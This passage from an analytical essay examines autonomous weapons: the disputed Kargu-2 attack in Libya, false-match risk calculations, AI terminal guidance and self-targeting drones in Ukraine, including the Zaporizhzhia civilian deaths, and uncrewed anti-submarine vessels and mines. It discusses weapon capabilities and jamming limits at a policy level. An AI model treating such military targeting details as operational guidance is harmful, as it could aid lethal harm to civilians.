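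The Panel's wording does not establish that a Kargu-2 targeted soldiers autonomously, although news organisations presented this as the first time such a weapon had done so. Because the Panel wrote "or", any particular attack could have come from a drone with a pilot on the ground. The Panel gave no date for a Kargu-2 strike. The offensive began on 27 March 2020, and Bode and Watts date the Kargu-2's alleged attack to that month, but the Panel's table lists 27 May as the date it identified the weapon's transfer to Libya.

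The Panel also did not report that a Kargu-2 had killed or injured anyone. It mentioned "significant casualties" in the next paragraph, but in context the phrase refers to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems. Bode and Watts, however, cite it as a possible hint of human deaths in the battle.

The passage about data connectivity is also ambiguous. In 2018, STM advertised a function that let a user enter a target's coordinates for the Kargu-2 to fly to and attack. A weapon used this way needs no data link after launch, but a person has chosen the location. The Panel's word "find" implies that the weapon searched for its targets, though the Panel does not explain in that paragraph how it knew this or whether anyone had used the function in a strike.

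STM denied the claim. Its chief executive at the time said the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pushed the button, and that the company used autonomy mostly for navigation and for telling people, animals and vehicles apart. A spokesperson dismissed the report's information as speculative and unverified.

STM's earlier advertising makes the denial harder to accept. Before the report appeared, the company advertised the Kargu-2 as having "both autonomous and manual modes" and deep-learning software. Afterwards it dropped the word "autonomous" from its description of the drone and emphasised the person in the loop. Bode and Watts think STM most likely changed the wording without changing the drone. But the earlier advertising is also weak evidence, since firms often call a drone autonomous when it merely corrects its own course towards a target that a person has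 picked.

The Kargu-2 could therefore plausibly search for and attack a target without an operator. It is unknown whether it did so in Libya, or whether the target was a person.

In the 2018 promotional film, the Kargu-2 appears to identify a parked pick-up truck and then hits it. The Panel recorded a shipment to Haftar's forces of more than 600 four-wheel-drive vehicles for use as "technicals", which are light trucks with weapons fitted. In Libya at the time, a vehicle of that shape might have been a technical or a civilian vehicle.

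### A rough calculation of false matches

An illustrative calculation, not based on any real weapon, shows how the size of a search affects the danger to such vehicles. Suppose a munition searches 200 square kilometres for military trucks, and each square kilometre contains on average 0.05 civilian vehicles that look similar. The munition will encounter an average of 200 × 0.05 = 10 of them. Suppose its software has a 2% chance of mistaking any one of them for a target.

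Suppose a munition has a 98% chance of correctly rejecting each look-alike, and it meets ten of them before any real target. The chance that it rejects all ten is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82%, so the chance of at least one false match is about 18%. If the commander halves the search area and the munition meets only five look-alikes, the risk falls to about 10% with the same software. This is why limits on area count as a form of human control.

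A longer search also raises the risk, because traffic moves. If two more look-alikes drive into the original area every hour, the munition will have met 20 of them after five hours, and the risk will have risen to about 33%.

Good intelligence also lowers the risk of a false match. Suppose the area contains one real target, which is equally likely to come at any point in the sequence, and the munition always recognises and attacks it. The chance of a false match before then is about 9%, roughly the same benefit as halving the area. But if the target drove away before the munition arrived, the risk goes back up to 18%, because the munition will meet only civilian vehicles. Searching on old intelligence is therefore dangerous, however good the software.

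The limits help little where there are many civilians. Over a town with five look-alikes per square kilometre, a munition searching 200 square kilometres would encounter a thousand of them, and a false match would be practically certain. Halving the area to 100 square kilometres would still leave a false match practically certain. To bring the risk back to 18%, the commander would have to confine the search to two square kilometres.

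They also help less if the error rate is higher than tests suggested. A rate of 2% in clear weather might become 20% in smoke, or in a country whose trucks the software has never encountered. The risk over the full area would then be about 89%, and halving the area would only reduce it to 67%. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. If the software always mistakes one common make of farm truck for a military one, it will misidentify the first such truck it detects, even in a small area.

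The calculation includes only mistaken identifications, so it leaves out the strike on the radar beside the clinic, which was a correct match. Tight limits would have made that strike less likely too, but only if whoever set them had considered the clinic.

The Harpy is less likely to strike a civilian object by mistake than a weapon that looks for trucks, because few civilian objects transmit like an air-defence radar. Bode and Watts are right to worry about the change in targets. A commander who would let a weapon search a large area for radars should limit a search for trucks to a much smaller area.

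### Weapons that search for people

The ICRC objects to autonomous weapons that target people, however small the search area, and Bode and Watts want a treaty to forbid such weapons. A sensor may fail to detect that a soldier is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, or that a civilian who joined the fighting is no longer taking part. The law prohibits attacks on people in any of these situations.

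The false-match calculation fails here if the target profile is simply "a human being", because software that works perfectly will match every civilian it detects. Designers could narrow the profile by adding a rifle or a uniform, but police officers and hunters carry rifles, and a wounded soldier still wears a uniform. Press reports in 2020 said the Kargu-2 had facial recognition, which might identify a particular commander but would not show whether he was trying to surrender.

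Bode and Watts add the moral argument that a person about to shoot can always show mercy, even when the law would permit the shot, and that a weapon that fires on a sensor match removes this possibility. They admit that many people in war do not show mercy.

Manufacturers can answer that their anti-personnel weapons do none of this, because an operator approves each strike. If so, they have little reason to oppose the ICRC's rule, which would forbid only a use they say they do not offer.

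A more serious reply builds on the American position. According to Watts, the United States argues in Geneva that the legality and ethics of an autonomous weapon depend on where people use it, and that autonomy can reduce harm to civilians. If civilians left a trench line a year ago, a munition that searches only that trench for ten minutes and attacks the people it finds there may endanger fewer civilians in the nearest village than an artillery barrage would. Limiting the search area mostly separates soldiers from civilians, but it does not protect a soldier in the trench who is wounded or has his hands up. Artillery might also kill him, but without singling him out and steering towards him.

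Critics can also object that the line between objects and people is less clear than the ICRC's rule suggests. A weapon that attacks tanks kills their crews, who may also want to surrender, so Amoroso and Tamburrini want a person to approve attacks on occupied vehicles. The objection has some force, but a crew can stop matching the target profile by leaving the tank and moving away, while an infantryman who surrenders still matches a profile based on human shape.

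The case for autonomous anti-personnel weapons also depends on comparing them with artillery. Where the data link works, an armed force could use the same munition and have an operator approve each strike. It would be just as precise, and the operator might notice someone raising their hands to surrender. The comparison with artillery is fair only when the operator cannot stay in contact, as often happens to drone crews in Ukraine under heavy jamming.

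## Attack drones in Ukraine that finish the strike without an operator

The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone steers by live video, and often loses the picture just before the drone reaches its target. Hills and buildings can block the radio signal as the drone descends, and the target may have a jammer beside it. Kateryna Bondar's March 2025 CSIS report *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, based on dozens of interviews, describes portable Russian jammers that protect a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment. Larger transmitters cover much wider areas, and Ukraine's own jamming also disrupts Ukrainian drones. Even when the link works, the signal can lag by two or three seconds. Frontline operators told CSIS that the success rate for most missions with small, cheap FPV drones is only 10 to 15%.

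One remedy for radio jamming is to control the drone through a fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot affect. The pilot can then watch and steer to the end, though War Room (2025), the online journal of the US Army War College, reports that countermeasures are already in development. The other remedy is terminal guidance, which Ukrainians call last-mile targeting. Software guides the drone once the pilot has picked a target, so the link to the pilot is needed only until then. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* compares the software to the focus tracking in an ordinary digital camera.

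### The last chance to judge and the last chance to cancel

CSIS describes an attack with the VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian guidance system. The pilot flies the drone towards the area while watching the video. If jamming interrupts the link, the drone can hold its height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. The pilot then searches for a target, confirms it by eye and locks on. From that point the software flies the drone. If the link survives, the pilot can still make small corrections, for example to hit a tank where its armour is thinnest.

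Lock-on is therefore the last moment at which the pilot is sure of being able to judge the target. Judging it later requires video, and acting on that judgement requires the drone to still be receiving commands. If the link fails at lock-on, the pilot can do neither. Even with a working link, a pilot who sees a child run towards the truck can prevent the strike only if the software accepts a command to abort or a large enough change of course. CSIS mentions small corrections but no abort command.

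How long the drone then flies alone depends on its distance from the target. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* gives a range of 100 to 1,000 metres for on-board guidance. RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, gives 400 to 500 metres for one common module, and CSIS reports lock-on at up to two kilometres in the best conditions. The table assumes that the drone flies at 100 km/h (about 28 metres a second) and a person walks at 1.4 metres a second.

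| Distance at lock-on | Time to impact | Distance a person walks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 4 seconds | 5 m |
| 500 m | 18 seconds | 25 m |
| 1 km | 36 seconds | 50 m |
| 2 km | 72 seconds | 100 m |

A pilot who locks on when the drone is one kilometre from the target and keeps the link until it is 300 metres away can watch for another 25 seconds. The drone then flies for 11 seconds with nobody watching. A three-second signal delay leaves the pilot about 22 seconds to notice something and react.

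A military truck will still be military 36 seconds later, and the software can follow it if it moves, but the people near it may have changed. In that time, someone 50 metres away can walk up to it, and a car travelling at 50 km/h can arrive from half a kilometre away. A careful pilot therefore has to check the surroundings as well as the truck before locking on. The judgement will probably still hold at impact on an empty road, but it may not beside a busy junction. A soldier also has time to drop his weapon and raise his hands, and the pilot cannot stop the strike without a link to the drone.

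The gap grows if the drone has to fly further to a target that a person has already chosen. In a test that the Kyiv Independent watched, an American V-BAT reconnaissance drone photographed a car and sent the pictures to a cheap attack drone, which used them to find the same car. Rain blurred the attack drone's camera, and the drone flew off course for about 20 minutes before recovering. The method could extend terminal guidance to 100 kilometres or more. Flying 100 kilometres at 100 km/h takes an hour, long enough for someone to drive a parked car away and for another car to take its place.

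When a drone chooses its own target after losing its link to the operator, nobody has looked at the object it will hit. A person has judged only that the area is likely to contain lawful targets and little else. Under terminal guidance, a person has assessed the particular target, such as a truck, though that judgement is slightly out of date when the drone strikes. Most of the drones with on-board guidance that Ukraine and Russia use appear to be of this semi-autonomous kind, but both countries have been testing drones that choose their own targets.

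### What Ukraine and Russia have fielded

According to CSIS, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance in 2024, about 0.5% of nearly two million drones in total. Bondar told Breaking Defense (2025) that she thought the armed forces were aiming for AI guidance in at least half of the drones they bought in 2025, which would be about a million. DroneXL (2026), a trade site, describes last-mile targeting as standard practice across Ukraine's FPV fleet by October 2025.

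The Fourth Law, a company founded by Yaroslav Azhnyuk, makes one of the best-known guidance modules, the TFL-1. It consists of a camera and a small computer, and CSIS puts its price at $50 to $100. *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* (UAS Vision) reports that the defence ministry has certified the module and that roughly 20 brigades use it. The drone maker Vyriy announced in September 2025 that it would mass-produce drones with the module built in. *Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone* (Smith, April 2026) reported that another model had received the official code that allows the state to buy it in bulk. DroneXL stresses that a human picks every target at this level of autonomy.

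Most published hit rates come from people who make or use these systems. CSIS reports that guidance raises the rate from around 10 to 20% to around 70 to 80%. Interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on these figures, but CSIS did not measure them. Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that, according to preliminary results, his product had raised one brigade's rate from 20% to 80%. He told Litnarovych of UNITED24 Media that it raises hit rates by a factor of two to four. Defence Matters reports the company's claim that the product adds only about 10% to the cost of each drone, and notes that nobody has published independent test data.

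RBC-Ukraine reports that the first ten test launches of the TFL-1 all hit their targets. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because a module with a true hit rate of 80% would hit every target in about one in nine sets of ten launches.

The size of the improvement also depends on the pilot. Highly skilled pilots already hit 30 to 50% of the time, according to CSIS, so a rise to 70 or 80% would multiply their hit rate by between 1.4 and 2.7. If units gave the new drones to their best crews, or kept them for easier targets, some of the reported gain would not come from the software. A "hit" here means landing within what operators call a reasonable radius, so the drone will probably strike a tank but may not disable it.

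The researcher Gerald Mako writes in a Small Wars Journal commentary, *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), that Ukraine officially fields no systems that select and engage targets without human involvement and prohibits AI "during the final stage of target interception". Taken literally, this prohibition would rule out the terminal guidance that Ukrainian units use every day, so it presumably concerns the choice of target. CSIS found that Ukrainian law and policy contain no formal definition of an autonomous weapon, which makes it hard to tell where such a rule begins to apply.

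Ukraine has nevertheless tested weapons that use AI to select their own targets. Mykhailo Fedorov, by then a former defence minister, told The New York Times in July 2026 that Ukrainian forces were trying them out in Russian-annexed Crimea. The targets were fuel storage and military equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

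Russia's clearest case is the V2U, an attack drone that Tom's Hardware says has been in combat since February 2025. Ukrainian military intelligence examined one and found, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, that a small Nvidia computer called the Jetson Orin lets it fly and select targets by itself, and that it navigates by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the terrain. These reports do not show how often its crews let it choose targets. The evidence is even less clear for the Lancet, Russia's better-known loitering munition, because the references to artificial intelligence that Bode and Watts found do not establish whether its operator or its software picks the target.

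### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. On 24 August The New York Times reported that an experimental AI system had been controlling the drone. Other outlets' accounts over the next few days draw on that article, and the most detailed is Meduza's *NYT* (2026).

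Ukrainian officials and investigators told the newspaper why they thought the drone was autonomous. It flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The Molniya drones they examined had cameras and Jetson Orin computers but no antennas for contact with an operator. The Russians had not encrypted the data, so experts could view the stored terrain images and the code. They said the code showed which types of object the software had learned to recognise and attack.

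They inferred from this that operators had sent the drone to the petrol station, where the software was to pick the exact target, probably propane tanks. According to Tom's Hardware, the drone failed to clear an apartment building before reaching the station, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

The reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones and photographed the computer in each. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that these were Jetson Orin modules. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article. Outside evidence therefore confirms that some Russian drones carry this computer. The claims about the radio silence, the meaning of the code and the condition of the fatal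 drone come only from Ukrainian officials and experts, who had direct access to the evidence but whose country is a party to the war.

Their evidence shows that no operator could have steered the drone by radio at the end, because it had no antenna. That alone does not prove that software chose the target, since a drone can also fly to a fixed point by matching the ground against stored images. The code is better evidence, because it contains a list of target types, which would be of little use to a drone that only had to reach a map position. But the code shows only what the software could do, and because the drone crashed on the way, it is unclear whether it had picked out a tank at all on 6 July. The evidence is still much better than that for the Kargu-2's alleged attack in Libya.

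Headlines such as *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) leave out the people who sent the drone. According to the reported facts, someone chose a petrol station in a city as the target, and that decision needs a legal justification whatever the software did afterwards. The three people seem to have died because the drone flew into a building, not because software mistook them for a target. A pilot watching the video might have avoided the building, but might also have hit the petrol station.

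Bondar called the strike the first documented case in which a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killed civilians. Neither Meduza nor The Insider quotes a Russian official on who approves such attacks. Tom's Hardware reports that Zaporizhzhia's defenders have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition.

### An earlier claim about Ukrainian drones

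According to a separate report, Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers in 2024. Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) traces the report to a New Scientist article of 10 June 2026, whose source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the owner of a Ukrainian drone company.

According to dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, Kokhanovskyy said the test involved ten quadcopters near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. Each was to fly three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switch to a "Terminator mode" and search for targets by itself. He said the drones killed several soldiers and destroyed a truck. AvBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying "everything it sees will be killed" and reports that his company has not repeated the trial.

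A person on foot could have walked more than 800 metres in those ten minutes, before the search began. Whoever launched the drones was relying on the only people in the area being Russian soldiers who were still fighting.

Mako wrote in August that Kyiv had not officially confirmed the test and probably would not. OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, nevertheless calls it the "first confirmed instance" of AI systems killing people in combat. Tom's Hardware also mentions the 2024 killings without qualification, but its wording leaves it unclear whether Fedorov had confirmed them. The claim is plausible, since software that can recognise a person or a truck can be set to steer towards one. But it comes from a man who makes such drones, and Bondar suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about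 AI in Ukrainian drones.

### Why these attacks leave few records

Kokhanovskyy's drones sent back no video, so any count of the dead must have come from another source, such as a reconnaissance drone or troops nearby.

A drone with a data link sends its video to the pilot, who can record it. The recording may show what the target looked like, who was close by and when the pilot locked on. If the link then fails, the recording lacks the last few seconds but still includes the pilot's decision. A drone that selects its target without a link sends nothing to record, and the explosion will often destroy any images stored on board.

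The attacking force holds most of the evidence that survives a strike, and the other side has only the wreckage. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia learned as much as they did partly because some drones failed to explode and the Russians had left the data unencrypted. CSIS reports that Ukraine encrypts its own software to keep Russia from copying it. This makes military sense, but as a result investigators might learn much less from a Ukrainian drone that failed to explode.

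Mako warns that without operator logs or video, it is very difficult to check whether an attack was lawful or determine who was responsible, and easier for a state to deny a violation. An officer who had taken every reasonable precaution would also struggle to prove it.

The lack of records also affects the next attack. A commander who launches 50 such drones and sees no pictures may learn that 30 exploded, but not how many hit a civilian car. The commander then cannot tell whether the software's error rate in the field is close to its rate in tests, and so cannot judge how small the search area needs to be. Armed forces could reduce the problem by sending a second drone to film each attack, although jamming may cut off that drone's video too. They could also keep the mission settings and the intelligence behind every launch, which would make it possible to assess the commander's decision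 even if nobody could establish what the drone had detected.

### The case for delegation and the objection to it

The first military argument for these drones is that they keep soldiers out of direct combat, which CSIS describes as an existential need for Ukraine. The Kyiv Independent puts Russia's advantage in manpower at about three to one. If operators are right that guidance cuts the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two, crews launch less often and give the enemy less time to find them. Training is also much shorter, which matters to an army that loses experienced pilots. Soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day.

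Letting software finish the strike can also protect bystanders. A drone that loses its link and has no onboard guidance still comes down with explosives on board, and may hit whatever lies ahead. If software can steer it to the vehicle the pilot selected, the strike is more likely to follow a human decision.

Supporters can extend the argument to drones that choose their own targets, because terminal guidance works only if the pilot sees the target before the link fails, and strong long-range jamming may prevent that. Azhnyuk believes that full autonomy could multiply the strength of Ukraine's FPV forces "by a factor of 100". The argument is particularly strong for interceptors that hunt Russia's long-range Shahed-type drones. Software may follow a Shahed's manoeuvres better than a pilot with a delayed picture. Shaheds also have no one on board, so nobody has to judge whether the target is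 a civilian, although falling wreckage is still a danger.

The objection is that the evidence for guided drones does not carry over to drones that select their own targets. A hit rate of 80% means that four in five drones reached the target a pilot had picked. It does not measure whether software would have picked a lawful one. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that Ukrainian systems can tell a tank from a human being, but that nobody has worked out how to make them tell a soldier from a civilian, or a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one. Much of their training data comes from cheap analogue cameras. If a drone selected the wrong person, greater accuracy would make it more likely to kill him.

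The objection is stronger when a soldier is trying to surrender. CSIS quotes a captured Russian soldier who said he saw only drones on the battlefield, and no Ukrainian soldiers until he surrendered. A soldier in that position may have only a drone's camera to signal to, and if the drone has no link to an operator, no one will see him.

Supporters can still argue that a short search endangers few civilians at the front line, because most have left. That argument doesn't apply to long-range attacks, in which drones spend a long time over Russian cities. For that reason, the Kyiv Independent sees no chance that Ukraine will soon let those drones choose targets.

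Ukraine's long-range strikes also show that people can still choose the target when the operator has no video. An operator of the Lyutyi, a drone that Ukraine uses against oil refineries, told CSIS that he receives a 15- to 20-page document on the target and the route before a mission. The target may be more than 1,250 kilometres away, and he often works without video. A refinery does not move, so analysts can study it for days and their conclusions will still largely hold when the drone arrives.

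Jamming therefore best justifies letting a drone select its own target when the target is mobile, beyond the reach of a cable-controlled drone, and unseen before the link fails. A commander also knows least about these targets at launch. That may be acceptable when the targets are enemy drones in the air, but with trucks and people on the ground, the commander would be relying on software to make distinctions that, according to Bondar, it cannot yet make.

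## Sea Hunter and other uncrewed systems that hunt submarines

A submerged submarine is almost always a warship. The exceptions include a few small research and tourist submersibles and some crude boats built by drug smugglers, but deep water has no equivalent of the farm truck that can be mistaken for an army lorry. Navies can therefore argue for giving software more freedom at sea than on land, where it cannot yet tell soldiers from civilians. They can also cite the CAPTOR, a US Navy mine from the Cold War designed to attack submarines without anyone approving the shot.

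### What DARPA set out to build

Diesel-electric submarines are very quiet when they run on batteries, and following one occupies an expensive warship or submarine for as long as the pursuit lasts. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, set up the Anti-Submarine Warfare Continuous Trail Unmanned Vessel (ACTUV) programme to develop a cheap vessel that could do the job instead.

DARPA's programme page, *ACTUV*, lists three goals. The first was a ship that nobody would ever need to board, so that designers could leave out the crew's quarters and build something faster than a diesel-electric submarine at a fraction of the size and cost. The second was software that could run the ship for months and over thousands of kilometres under "sparse remote supervisory control". The software had to obey the rules of navigation and cope with "an intelligent adversary", meaning a submarine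 captain trying to get away. The third was sensors that could continuously track the quietest submarines.

"Sparse" supervision implies that people would check in occasionally while software made most of the hourly choices about course and speed. Marine Technology News' *Unmanned Submarine-Hunter Contract Awarded* (2012) reported that DARPA had given the contract for phases two to four to Science Applications International Corporation, which renamed itself Leidos in 2013. The vessel also had to avoid ordinary ships, and DARPA's *Wanted* (2015) asked industry for automated lookouts so that it could follow the international collision rules in all weather, day or night.

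The result was Sea Hunter, a vessel about 40 metres long that can reach 27 knots. It was christened in April 2016 (DARPA, 2016). Pellerin (2016), writing for the Defense Department's news service, said it could spend months at sea without a crew "but always under human supervision". According to Fortune (2016), people stayed on board during the trials as a safety net, and the ship would carry no weapons. The magazine also reported that the two-year test was meant to prove the ship's technology, including its navigation and piloting. DARPA handed Sea Hunter to the Office of Naval Research in January 2018.

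Public information since then covers navigation much more than trailing. ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos Seahawk, Sea Hunter Demonstrate Navy Capabilities* reports that Sea Hunter took part in the RIMPAC naval exercise in 2026 and travelled more than 2,000 nautical miles autonomously from Hawaii to San Diego. Leidos claims over 200,000 nautical miles of safe autonomous operation for its vessels and software together. These distances do not show whether Sea Hunter could keep trailing a submarine whose captain was trying to evade it. No published trial appears to have shown it doing so for weeks or months, the duration DARPA originally intended.

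Fletcher (2026), in *US Navy to deploy unmanned systems with surface forces this year*, reports that Sea Hunter and its sister ship Seahawk are no longer experimental. The Navy uses them for surveillance, and they send data to crewed ships, which use it to hunt submarines. This job is more modest than the one DARPA had planned, and it leaves a human crew closer to the pursuit.

### Following, identifying and attacking

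A navy can automate the first of these tasks without automating the other two, and the consequences of a mistake differ greatly among the three.

The vessel follows a possible submarine by staying in contact with it. If it follows the wrong submarine, or a whale, it wastes time and fuel until someone notices the mistake. The operator can order it to stop following at any point.

Sonar may identify an object as a submarine, and the noise of its machinery and propeller may reveal its class. The class does not always reveal the owner, because countries export submarines. Russia, China, India, Iran, Algeria and Vietnam have all operated the Russian-designed Kilo class. An analyst with earlier recordings may recognise an individual boat, but this is harder if nobody has recorded the boat or if its propeller has just been replaced.

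An unbroken trail can make a submarine easier to identify. If people watched it leave its home port and a vessel has followed it ever since, they know whose it is without relying on its sound. If the vessel loses contact, they can no longer be sure, because the next submarine it detects may be a different one.

An attack cannot be undone, and American officials treated it separately from the start. At the christening, deputy defense secretary Robert Work raised the possibility of arming Sea Hunter some day. According to Stewart's *US Military Christens Self-piloting Ship*, he added that humans would make any decision to use offensive lethal force. The word "offensive" leaves room for weapons that fire by themselves in defence, which could matter for a ship whose job is to stay close to a submarine. If the submarine turned towards the ship, a defensive weapon might do the same thing as an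 offensive one.

Work also gave a reason for arming such a ship. The US Department of Defense quoted him as saying that it could sit over the horizon and do things "you don't want a manned platform to do", especially where an enemy can threaten ships. Such an enemy can probably also jam their communications, so it would be hardest to ask a person for permission in the places where an armed version would be most useful.

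Ten years later, officials talk more freely about weapons. Seahawk has sailed with the aircraft carrier USS Theodore Roosevelt, the first time an American carrier group has deployed with an uncrewed vessel of that size. In October 2026, the acting Navy secretary, Hung Cao, said of it, "Imagine having more guns out there," according to The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time*. But Seahawk was unarmed when Leidos delivered it in 2021 with surveillance equipment and a submarine-tracking sonar, and the Navy has not released its current configuration. Berliner Zeitung's *Seahawk* notes that nobody has confirmed any weapons on board and that people can still supervise the ship and intervene remotely.

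### CAPTOR and Hammerhead

The Mark 60 CAPTOR (short for "encapsulated torpedo") was a mine that detected, classified and attacked submarines by itself. Aircraft or submarines laid the mines in deep water to form a barrier. According to Military Periscope, each one consisted of an anchor and a container with a Mark 46 torpedo, a threat analyser and a library of acoustic signatures. The mine listened with passive sonar, which makes no sound of its own. When it classified a noise as an enemy submarine, it released the torpedo, which homed in on the target.

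CAPTOR was therefore an autonomous weapon system in the full sense, and its target profile was a sound. The people who laid the barrier decided where it went, when it became active and which signatures counted as a match, but they did not know which submarine would set off a mine, or when. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy excludes mines and unarmed platforms, so it would cover neither CAPTOR nor an unarmed Sea Hunter.

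The VP-4 Association, a veterans' group from an American patrol squadron, writes that CAPTOR could tell ships from submarines and attacked only submerged targets. That restriction gave civilians substantial protection, since merchant ships stay on the surface. It should also have spared a submarine that had surfaced to surrender. Telling an enemy submarine from a friendly one is much harder than telling a submarine from a ship. The signature library suggests that CAPTOR could attempt this, but it isn't evidence of how well CAPTOR did it.

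CAPTOR is sometimes a useful but limited precedent in arguments about autonomy. Seapower's *Navy is Pushing Advances in Offensive Mine Warfare* records that the US Navy kept it for years and withdrew it in 2001. There is no public record of a CAPTOR firing at an enemy in war. Its history shows that a navy was willing to own such a weapon, but not how often the mine would have attacked the wrong submarine.

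The Navy began work on a successor, Hammerhead, in 2018. It follows the same design but uses a newer torpedo, the Mark 54, and modern, longer-range sensors. According to Scott's *General Dynamics Mission Systems to prototype Hammerhead encapsulated mine*, the Navy asked for a mine able to "detect, classify, and defeat" submarines. An uncrewed underwater vehicle is to lay it, openly or in secret. Military Periscope's *Hammerhead ASW mine* identifies that vehicle as the Orca, the US Navy's extra-large uncrewed submarine.

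Marine Technology Reporter (2024) adds that Hammerhead, unlike CAPTOR, has remote control, "which means it can legally be positioned in peacetime". The reasoning is presumably that a remotely controlled mine endangers nobody until someone switches it on. This is plausible on the high seas but much less convincing near another country's submarine ports, where the magazine says the Navy could secretly put Hammerhead. A coastal state would object to a foreign minefield in its territorial waters even if nobody had activated it.

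"Remote control" could also mean either that a commander can turn the whole minefield on and off or that an operator approves each torpedo. The magazine does not say which the Navy intends. If a commander can only turn the minefield on and off, Hammerhead is still an autonomous weapon once active, though being able to turn it off is valuable. If an operator approves each torpedo, it is semi-autonomous, but it would need a reliable link to the seabed at the moment a submarine passes.

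Using an Orca to lay Hammerhead mines would spread the human decisions over a long period. Somebody would send out the Orca with a list of positions, and it would lay the mines days later. Somebody would then activate them, perhaps after weeks, and a submarine might arrive a month after that. Only the decision to activate the mines would be based on recent knowledge of the political situation, so it is the most important human decision if nobody approves each shot.

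### Which of the new systems are armed

Most uncrewed systems that navies now use against submarines carry sensors and leave the attack to crewed ships and aircraft. Britain's largest effort is Atlantic Bastion, a plan to cover the North Atlantic with uncrewed vessels, warships, aircraft and acoustic detection software. It is meant to "find, track and, if required, act against adversaries", according to the UK government's *UK unveils new undersea warfare technology to counter threat from Russia*.

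The first phase, Atlantic Net, finds and tracks submarines. In November 2026 the UK Ministry of Defence's *£90 million investment for new drones and sensors to protect undersea cables* described it as a surveillance service that would give submarine-hunting warships and Britain's Astute-class submarines earlier warning. A British company, Ocean Infinity Solutions, will help supply the service under the Royal Navy's direction. UA.News' *Royal Navy develops anti-submarine warfare service* reports that contractors will own and operate the equipment, with naval oversight. This is unremarkable for peacetime surveillance, but in a war, civilian staff who passed on a submarine's position for a torpedo attack might count as taking a direct part in the fighting. If so, they would lose their protection from attack while doing it.

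The British government also says that Atlantic Bastion's "digital targeting web" will let commanders make and carry out targeting decisions faster. This helps human judgement only if commanders can use the time saved to think. If the network delivers a sonar contact in one minute instead of 20, the commander gains 19 minutes to assess it, but loses that benefit if everyone then expects an answer within two minutes.

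Britain's other new submarine hunters are sensor carriers too. Proteus, an uncrewed helicopter that first flew in January 2026, has room for radar and sonobuoys (floating listening devices), according to New Atlas' *AI-piloted helicopter built to hunt submarines takes first flight*. Under AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States, Britain is developing equipment that uncrewed underwater vehicles can carry. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK sets pace on new undersea sensors to detect threats* lists two sensors and a "non-kinetic effector", a device that acts on a target without hitting it or blowing it up.

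Uncrewed submarines have begun to carry weapons. In September 2026 the Royal Navy's experimental uncrewed submarine Excalibur fired an American Mark 48 torpedo off the Scottish coast. Naval Today's *UK's uncrewed submarine fires torpedo in historic AUKUS trial* (2026) reported that this was the first time either Britain or the United States had launched a torpedo from an uncrewed undersea vessel. Sidharth Kaushal of the London think tank RUSI said the test showed that uncrewed systems can do more than surveillance, according to Gulf News' *US torpedo test-fired from UK sea drone for first time*.

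The test showed less about autonomy than the headlines suggest. Engineers checked that an American weapon would work mechanically, electrically and in software on a British vehicle. The test did not show that the vehicle could find a target, and it did not settle who would approve a shot at one. The torpedo was an inert practice version, according to OKdiario's *Primera vez para el Reino Unido y EEUU*, and the Royal Navy has said that Excalibur, as a demonstrator, will not carry out operational tasks. Naval Today lists command and control among the subjects of the next round of trials, which will use a different vehicle.

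Australia is closer to arming an uncrewed submarine for service. The Australian Department of Defence's *Equipping the Royal Australian Navy with next generation autonomous undersea vehicles* (2025) announced an A$1.7 billion contract for a fleet of Anduril's Ghost Sharks. In October 2026 the government revealed that they may carry up to 12 sea mines, a swarm of Anduril's Altius drones, or hidden supplies for troops, according to Defense Daily's *Australia Unveils New Anduril Ghost Shark UUV Payloads*. UA.News' *Australia approves equipping Ghost Shark with mines and drones* reports that the approval followed closed trials. An armed Ghost Shark's autonomy will depend largely on its cargo. The Altius may or may not require an operator to confirm each strike, and a submerged vehicle that releases a swarm may be far from any operator.

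The United States plans to field 36 medium uncrewed surface vessels by the end of September 2027. Their weapons would come in containers that crews can swap, and Fletcher reports that future containers could have a variety of destructive, or "kinetic", effects. An earlier American vessel, the Ranger, test-fired a missile in 2021. Because a container can hold either sensors or missiles, an observer may not be able to tell whether a ship is armed just by looking at it.

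### Half an hour to ask permission

Radio barely penetrates seawater. A submerged vehicle or mine has to send messages by sound, which is slow and carries little data, or put an antenna or buoy on the surface. Either method may give away its position. A person then has to study the reported contact, perhaps compare it with other intelligence and consult a superior, and send back an order.

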